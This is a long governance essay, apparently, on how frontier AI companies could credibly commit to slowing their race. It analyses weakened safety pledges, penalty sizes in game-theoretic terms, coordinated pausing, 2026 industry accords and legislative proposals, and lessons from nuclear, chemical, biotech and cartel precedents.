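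At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. They also agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks, with a deadline in February 2025. That month, the watchdog group Midas Project found that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to its announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Four more companies signed later, and in December METR counted twelve policies among the 20 signatories.

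It is also easier to check whether a developer has published a policy than whether the developer follows it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a status list based partly on companies' own survey answers, lists xAI as having substantially implemented its framework. But in its 2026 index, the institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached danger threshold to a deployment decision.

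These cases differ in how much a company's reputation is at risk.

| What happened to the promise | Example | What observers can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The company broke it | A Seoul signatory published no policy by the deadline | Anyone can confirm the breach |
| The company rewrote it | A developer removed or weakened a pledge to pause | The company still complies with its current policy |
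| It was too vague to break | A policy under which a company "may consider" a pause | Observers cannot agree on what would count as a breach |

Developers' promises are often vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Some discretion is reasonable when nobody knows which dangers will appear, but it also makes exposure less likely to damage a company's reputation.

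Even a sincere promise can be hard for outsiders to check. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would discover this. Without a test that outsiders can apply, Anthropic could continue indefinitely without breaking its promise.

### Promises rewritten before they came due

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the safeguards a dangerous model requires. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also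 keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The clause has a defence in game theory. A company that keeps burdensome safeguards while its rivals drop theirs gets the payoff S, and a promise to accept S forever is hard to believe. Stating the exception in advance is more honest than ignoring the rule later. But the clause differs from tit for tat, because OpenAI's announcement does not mention restoring the requirements once the rival adds safeguards. If every developer adopted such a clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

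Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this part of the revision. A separate critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" in any case, because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's leaders also make the final decision themselves, after advice from an internal safety group.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

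The case for this change is that a company that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer. Amodei has argued more generally that declining to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model supports part of this reasoning, since a firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down alone. A pledge limited to times when Anthropic is well ahead is therefore more believable than an unconditional one. It is also much weaker, because it does not apply in a close race, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

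The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers described a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and the institute urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers' grades therefore partly reflect one side of a debate, but the companies' policies are public, so the changes are easy to verify.

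A company can escape the burden of a pledge without breaking it by rewriting it. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while danger is distant and becomes hard to keep as the threshold approaches, which is when the company has most reason to change the text. Stelling and colleagues add that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Reputation can protect such a pledge only if people penalise a company for weakening it much as they would for breaking it.

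### Costly restraint

Anthropic's restraint lost it the Pentagon contract, and Amodei says the company has also repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes accepts near-term losses to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or has little choice. The contract is the clearest case because outsiders can confirm the loss. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic's other military work, and Amodei admitted that he did not know how the military had used its system in one deadly strike.

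OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company said the suspension put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced monitoring that adds about 20 percent in computing overhead. Both steps followed security incidents, so fear of another incident or of regulators may explain them as well as a wish to keep promises.

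InfoCom reported that Anthropic told TechCrunch its six-week delay in training new frontier models was unrelated to any safety incident. If so, the delay is better evidence of a willingness to hold back than a pause forced by an emergency would be. But Anthropic had not promised the delay beforehand, so it does not show that the company would keep a pledge it had come to regret. A pause that Anthropic had promised years earlier and carried out while it was behind would give rivals stronger evidence of that.

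## Agreements, auditors and penalties

A company that relies on its reputation can choose its own promises, judge for itself whether it has kept them, and rewrite them when they become expensive. An enforceable agreement settles these matters in advance. It has five parts:

- A limit, which defines what the companies may not do, such as start a training run of more than 120 million chip-hours.
- A trigger, which determines when the limit starts to apply. It can be a date, a test result or an incident.
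- A verifier, who can find out whether each company complies.
- A penalty, and someone able to impose it.
- A rule for resuming, which defines what must happen before the limit ends.

Negotiators have two reasons to settle the rule for resuming before companies agree to a pause. A company that doesn't know how the pause will end cannot estimate what it would lose by signing. And if each company may resume once it considers the danger over, each has a reason to reach that conclusion before its rivals do.

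### How large the penalty must be

Suppose companies A and B, with the standard payoffs, agree on restraint. A company that races pays a penalty F if the verifier catches it, which happens with probability d. This reduces the expected payoff from racing by d × F.

| Expected penalty | Racing while the rival holds back (restraint pays 3) | Racing while the rival races (restraint pays 0) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
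| 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Chicken |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | Restraint is dominant |

Without a penalty, a company gains T − R, or 2, by racing against a restrained rival, so the expected penalty, d × F, has to exceed 2 to deter it. If the verifier catches half of all breaches, the penalty must be above 4. If it catches a tenth, the penalty must be above 20.

A penalty that is too small can change companies' incentives without securing the agreement. With a penalty of 1.5, a company does better to hold back if its rival races, but it still gains by racing if its rival holds back. One company may then break the agreement while the other keeps to it.

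In the table, a company that races pays the penalty even if its rival races too. But a private agreement may lapse once one side breaks it, so that a company is penalized only for racing while its partner complies. An expected penalty of 2.5 then lowers T to 2.5 but leaves P at 1. The result is a stag hunt, in which each company does better by complying only if it is confident enough that the other will comply. A law that punishes racing whatever rivals do removes the need for that confidence.

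Someone must also be able to collect the penalty. If a company wins the race by breaking the agreement, its former partners may be unable to make it pay. Companies could deposit money with a third party when they sign, but this deters only breaches worth less than the deposit.

### Promises that wait for rivals

A conditional commitment protects companies from holding back alone. Each company signs a promise that takes effect only when enough rivals have signed it too. If too few sign, the signatories lose nothing. If enough sign and the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough, they get the payoff for mutual restraint (R) instead of the payoff for mutual racing (P).

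It is difficult to decide how many companies must sign before an agreement takes effect. Suppose there are five companies and each is 90 percent likely to sign, independently of the others. There is a 59 percent chance that all five sign and a 92 percent chance that at least four do. But if four are enough, each company would prefer to stay out and race against four restrained rivals. Requiring all five removes that temptation but also gives each company a veto, which it can use to bargain for a weaker limit.

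Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) criticized Amodei's September plan for committing Anthropic, on its own, only to being monitored, while making any slowdown depend on others. That condition is defensible, because a company level with a racing rival can do little about the danger alone. But the plan is not yet an offer that a rival could accept. It would need to name the companies that have to sign and the limit that Anthropic would then observe.

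### Pausing together when a test fails

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a five-step agreement designed around a trigger. Alaga and Schuett developed the scheme at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

1. Developers or outside organisations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
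2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The developer or a third party notifies the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
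5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Unlike under a general moratorium, developers in this scheme pause only after a model fails a test. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But they don't define how dangerous a result must be to count as a failure, or which models count as similar. A developer that has to pause because a rival's model failed will have a strong reason to argue that its own model is different.

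False alarms become more frequent as more companies join. Suppose five companies each test two models a year, and each test has a 5 percent chance of failing a model that is safe. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 40 percent, and each false alarm stops the whole group. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let through more models that are dangerous. Developers can also avoid a pause by not testing hard, so the verifier has to check the tests as well as the pauses. Alaga and Schuett suggest whistleblower programmes, or a third party with the right to read documents and interview employees.

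They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a company pause.

| Version | What makes a company pause | Where it is likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A company skips the tests or plays down the result |
| Collective agreement | A promise to the other participants | Competition law forbids the agreement, or non-members race ahead |
| Single auditor | An agreement to stop if any model fails the auditor's tests | One mistake by the auditor stops everyone, and companies may lean on an auditor they pay |
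| Legal duty | A law that requires tests and pauses | Lawmakers act too late, or companies move work abroad |

The single auditor can notify all the developers at once without passing on one developer's plans to another, which is an advantage over direct contact between them. Alaga and Schuett think using a third party might also avoid some antitrust concerns. Each developer's contract with the auditor would have to give the auditor the right to warn the others.

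### Sharing the gains

Companies can also weaken the incentive to race by making it less harmful to lose. Suppose a company that races alone must pay its restrained rival 2.5, which leaves each with 2.5. If its rival holds back, a company then gets 3 by holding back too and 2.5 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 2.5 by holding back and 1 by racing. Restraint is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The payment reduces both the temptation to race and the fear of being left behind, whereas a fine paid to an outsider affects only the racer.

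How much sharing reduces the risk of disaster depends on whether the teams know their own skill. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, with two teams and a skill weight of 1, consider a sharing agreement that halves what a team loses when its rival wins. The agreement cuts the risk from 50 percent to zero if neither team knows its own skill, but only from 67 to 56 percent if each team does, which is more realistic. The winner also has to share after it has won, when it may be too powerful for anyone to force it to.

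In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a rival that comes close to building AGI first, provided the rival is safety-conscious and shares OpenAI's values. This assist clause offers the leader help instead of money. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to later agreements.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to give up the race if a rival is close enough to winning and careful enough about safety. A leader that believed this promise could take more time over safety without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI itself judges whether a rival meets these conditions, and the charter sets no penalty for breaking the promise. OpenAI's investors would also have to accept giving up the race without any agreed share of the winner's profits.

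The clause also fits poorly with OpenAI's current view of competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 OpenAI statement, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they want many companies to succeed and do not want a race with a sole winner. A company that stopped competing to help the leader would make a sole winner more likely.

### A broker that charges for speed

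*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) addresses who would pay for a regulator that has no government behind it. It proposes a broker that arranges deals in which AI companies share computing power, data or research findings. Because these deals speed up the race, the broker charges a fee for each one and spends the money on making AI safer. The fee acts as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity does to others.

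The proposal builds on Tan's model, in which a disaster strikes everyone alike and so deters nobody. Let V be the value of the technology, I the cost of deploying it first, f the share of the market that goes to the follower, D each company's loss in a disaster, and π the chance that deployment goes safely. The leader gets

(1 − f)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower gets fπV − (1 − π)D. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/((1 − 2f)π), whatever the size of D. But leading brings an expected profit only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − f)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the Suicide Region, because companies there deploy even though they expect to lose.

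With I = 1, f = 0.25, D = 10 and π = 0.8, the Suicide Region runs from 2.5 to 5. It disappears when π reaches 95 percent. If safety research reduces the remaining chance of failure at a rate of 10 percent a year, π takes about 14 years to rise from 80 to 95 percent. If the broker's fees also raise that rate by 10 percentage points every year, π takes about 4.4 years to reach 95 percent.

Kapelko sets the fee equal to the extra expected loss from the earlier deployment. If the technology in the example is worth 3 to each of two companies and grows in value by 10 percent a year, then by Kapelko's formula a deal that increases its value by 5 percent brings deployment forward by a year. That year of research would have made failure 2 percentage points less likely, so the fee is 0.02 × 10, or 0.2. The deal is worth 0.3 to the two companies together, so they accept.

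Three conditions have to hold for the broker to stay in business:

- The fee must be lower than what the companies would spend on arranging the deal themselves.
- It must be lower than the deal's value to them.
- Companies that have met through the broker must not start dealing behind its back. Each saves 0.1 by doing so, and the broker responds by excluding it from future deals, which bring it 0.05 each. With one deal per period, exclusion deters only a company whose discount factor is above 2/3.

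Kapelko expects all three to hold comfortably for large AI companies. In this example, however, doubling D raises the fee to 0.4, which is more than the deal is worth. The companies then make no deal, which avoids the extra danger but leaves the safety fund empty. The broker can therefore raise money only when the danger is moderate.

Kapelko is more worried that safety research may also make AI more capable. The proof that the Suicide Region closes assumes that this leakage stays below a critical level and that companies keep making deals at a steady rate. Above that level, each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety, so more deals make matters worse. Even if everything works, the broker doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. It taxes cooperation that speeds them up, but it doesn't tax a company that races alone.

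### What developers proposed and signed in 2026

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year, with an international authority to inspect the developers. The tools for such a limit still did not exist in 2026, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition by employees of AI companies. Its July version had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

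The petition requests the ability to slow down, not a slowdown itself, and it binds nobody. It may still help companies in a stag hunt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Everyone who reads the list of signatories knows that senior people at rival companies share the concern, and that those people know this about each other.

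In September Amodei turned the concern into a plan with three steps.

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that this would involve a waiver from antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

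Under this plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they are. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His rivals' replies were friendly but short. Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier and promised to match the first step. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Both accepted the need for a limit but did not say what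 it should be.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported that each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

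On 3 December the White House and the companies added dates, which CNA listed.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. But Kumari observes in *US AI accord* that the accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method. Six auditors could apply six different standards, and rivals would then learn little from a good report on one company. The accord also sets no limit on pace, so a company could meet every deadline while developing AI as fast as it can.

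In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). The limits would be based on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Altman and Brockman expanded on the idea on 30 November, writing that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of several thresholds.

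Perplexity is a weak basis for an agreement between rivals. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom, Pachocki himself considers the values hard to compare between companies. The measure also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a company's models could become much more capable without approaching the limit. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time, but outsiders cannot verify them. Its proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

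A few hours before Altman and Brockman published their statement, Amodei proposed legal enforcement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarise his five principles.

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers that they license, examine models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block training, internal use or release.
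3. All frontier companies admit embedded evaluators.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to build future frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
5. A qualified agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Anthropic has started to follow parts of this on its own. It has delayed the main training of its next model until at least January, and it now waits 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model in capabilities research. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is also moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and has delayed the general release of some frontier models. Amodei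 describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The effect of the delay depends on how fast Anthropic was moving. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it previously made in 92 weeks. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) lists four from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google's releases came before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, so they do not show whether rivals will slow down in response.

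| | Limit | Verifier | Penalty | Exit or resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee petition | None; asks for tools to set one | None | None | None |
| Amodei's three steps | To be negotiated | Embedded evaluators | Left open | Left open |
| White House accord | None on pace | An auditor chosen by each company | None | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's common limits | Capability thresholds, without values | Left open | Left open | A company proceeds once it shows adequate safeguards |
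| Amodei's five principles | A waiting period, and thresholds without values | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government blocks the model | The wait ends, or the company meets the safety requirements |
| Anthropic's own measures | A six-week delay and a 14-day wait | METR and government institutes examine some of its work | None | Anthropic decides |

Amodei's legislative principles are the most complete of these, and the waiting period is the only numerical limit proposed for all companies. It caps how many generations of AI can build one another in a year. However quickly AI learns to do the research, a 90-day wait allows about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow up to 26, which is hardly a limit at present.

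A waiting period doesn't limit how much each generation improves, so a company could respond by making each advance larger. It could also train a series of models, none of which is significantly more capable than the last. The fifth principle is supposed to prevent this, but Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds. It is also difficult to check that a company is waiting. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where a model is training its own successor looks from outside like one where a model is answering questions about recipes. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could tell the difference.

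### A private agreement or a legal floor

Companies can agree faster than a legislature can act, and they know the technology better. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei made the argument about speed in September, when he urged companies to set standards together while laws were pending. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, adds that nobody yet knows which safety rules work, so he favours commitments that companies introduce early, in rough form, and keep improving. A premature law could lock in a bad rule.

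But a company that can change a rule to correct it could also drop the rule because it is expensive to follow. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting the companies update the tests but requiring a unanimous vote, or an outsider's consent, to weaken the limit or the penalty. Antitrust law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration.

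The main advantage of a minimum legal standard is that companies don't have to agree to it. In the example with five companies, a private agreement that all of them had to sign had a 59 percent chance of coming into force. A law also binds companies that would refuse to sign. The others then have less reason to fear being left behind, and can still compete by being safer than the law requires. Amodei argues that self-regulation cannot be enough, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He wants compulsory standards like those for aircraft and medicines.

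Laws already in force provide part of such a floor, but their penalties differ greatly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

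For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum EU fine is $1.5 billion. If regulators catch half of all breaches, that fine deters breaches worth up to $750 million to the company, while California's maximum fine deters those worth up to $500,000. Neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI. Anthropic supported transparency requirements in several state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer sufficient.

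A floor also has to define which companies it covers, usually by the number of calculations used to train a model. Hot Air relays the complaint that Anthropic's model legislation would set the threshold at 10²⁵, as the EU does, although today's frontier models use about 10²⁷. California chose 10²⁶, as did New York in its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, so a rule written for the leaders may eventually burden firms that are far behind them. Amodei says he wants the law to apply only to frontier companies. An agency could keep it limited to them by raising the threshold each year.

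In the United States, a federal law could also weaken existing protection if it overrode stricter state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's June proposal for what the company called reverse federalism, in which a federal law adopts the substance of recent and pending state laws. Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. thezvi agrees on both points. But Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft law from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws. Companies may publicly support federal minimum standards while negotiating for a law that stops states from exceeding them, so the text of a bill is better evidence of their position than an essay.

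Critics also fear that the leading companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Hot Air argues that Anthropic and people close to it have funded much of the small field of AI evaluators, and that compulsory audits would put Anthropic's associates in charge of its competitors. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control officials who could shut it down. These are serious objections to a badly designed law, but they do not favour private agreements, in which companies choose their own auditors and no official can overrule them. A government could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning evaluators to companies and paying the evaluators from an industry levy.

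A legal duty can also be too easy to satisfy. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an uncooperative company couldn't easily game, and thinks compulsory tests achieve little unless a bad result has consequences. Others consider this approach too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would need someone to verify compliance as much as a limit on the pace of development would.

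Private agreements can also become the basis for laws. The signatories of the White House accord acknowledged that it may make sense to turn their promises into law later, and Amodei hopes that Anthropic's experiments will show lawmakers how pacing could work. This helps if companies try out something demanding, but if they settle on internal controls without a limit on pace, a law that copies their practice won't limit pace either. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has said that AI companies should police themselves.

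## What past agreements between rivals show

No agreement among AI developers has run long enough to show whether it works. In other fields, some agreements between rivals lasted for decades, some changed little, and a signatory secretly violated one for almost twenty years. Most required less than a limit on the pace of AI development would, so they are an imperfect guide to what AI companies could sustain.

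### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but utilities across the United States saw that one careless operator could turn the public against all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a book based on well over a hundred interviews, Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change.

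The operators gave up privacy and staff time rather than sales. By 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors, INPO inspected every site every two years. A team of about 20 people spent five or six weeks on each inspection, including two weeks at the plant. A third of them were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. Engineers who came from a utility knew that a similar team would soon inspect their own plant.

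INPO grades each plant but does not publish the grades. Its president has traditionally shown them to the assembled chief executives once a year, so the head of a badly run utility has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums. If these pressures fail, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

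An account of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, by the campaign group TMIA (Three Mile Island Alert) shows how long this can take. In January 1986 INPO's president wrote to the chairman of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that standards there were "unacceptably low". That June an NRC report still described the operators as well qualified, with a positive attitude to safety. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant, where operators had been sleeping on duty and playing video games. INPO attacked the owner's recovery plan the following January, and both the president and the chairman of the company had left by the end of April. The plant restarted in 1989. The NRC had proposed a fine of $1.25 million, but a company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

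INPO's inspectors recognised the problem more than a year before the regulator acted, but their private warnings did not fix it, and the company's leaders left only after the plant had stood idle for months. The threat of closure also works only if the regulator is willing to close plants. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

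INPO still operates, and no US plant has since had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. Stricter NRC rules and operators' growing experience also contributed to that record. Cooperation was easier for the utilities than for most rivals, because most of them served their own regions at prices that regulators approved and did not lose customers by helping another plant run safely.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

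The chemical industry also feared for its shared reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the US trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash, who studied such programmes, notes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

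Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but none specified how much pollution a plant could emit. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox studied it.

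To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that US factories must file with the government. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

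The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies that stayed out. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in one statistical model. In a second model, which compared each company before and after it joined or left, membership had no significant effect. Few companies joined or left during those years, so the second model could easily have missed a small effect. Neither model gave any sign that members improved faster.

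Members were improving no faster than they had before 1990, while non-members had sped up. Total toxic emissions from the industry still fell by nearly half, so members could have believed that the programme was a success. King and Lenox suggest it may even have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

The study is limited because members may have reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers did, and its data provide little evidence about large accidents, which had first alarmed the public. King and Lenox still make a strong case that a safety label can protect poor performers when nobody checks it. The White House accord carries a similar risk because it lets each AI company pick its own auditor.

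The industry eventually accepted part of this criticism. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. Responsible Care still exists, but King and Lenox's results describe its early years, not its present form.

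### Biologists and recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, drug resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. The rivals were research groups competing to publish first, and they gave up several months of work in a promising field.

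The moratorium had no inspectors, but the scientific community was small and its members knew what others were working on. A researcher who broke the moratorium could get credit for the results only by publishing them, which would have exposed the breach. The main penalty was colleagues' disapproval. There is no well-known case of anyone breaking the moratorium.

The voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments ended at a conference of about 150 people at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The participants agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated danger, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this agreement into rules for the laboratories it funded. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. The NIH relaxed the rules over the following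 years as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

Few of the scientists at Asilomar had a commercial stake in the outcome. Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique, but Genentech, the first major company built on it, was not founded until 1976. Competitive pressure grew quickly after that. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was competing with other groups to clone the rat insulin gene. The team used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, that the NIH had not yet certified. It said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. The public learned of the breach months later from the journal *Science*.

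Berg warned in 2008 that scientists should settle such questions early, because it would be too late once company researchers dominated a field. Company researchers already dominate AI. A developer can also profit from a discovery without publishing it, for example by using a better training method on its own models, so the desire for credit gives less protection than it did in 1974.

### How long cartels last

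Cartels, or agreements between firms to keep prices high, are now mostly illegal, so members cannot ask a court to enforce them. Cartels harm customers, but they are useful evidence of whether commercial rivals can keep an agreement without legal enforcement.

Many rivals can sustain an agreement for years. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), Levenstein and Suslow reviewed earlier research and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, with averages in individual samples ranging from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, while many others lasted between five and ten years and a few survived for decades. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7.

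The reasons they ended depend on how researchers collected the cases.

| Evidence | Ended by cheating | Other important causes |
|---|---|---|
| Four samples of international cartels, mostly before 1990 | 24–59%, including open disagreements | New competitors or substitute products, wars |
| Case studies of 19 industries | Under 10% | New competitors in over a third of cases, failed bargaining in about a quarter |
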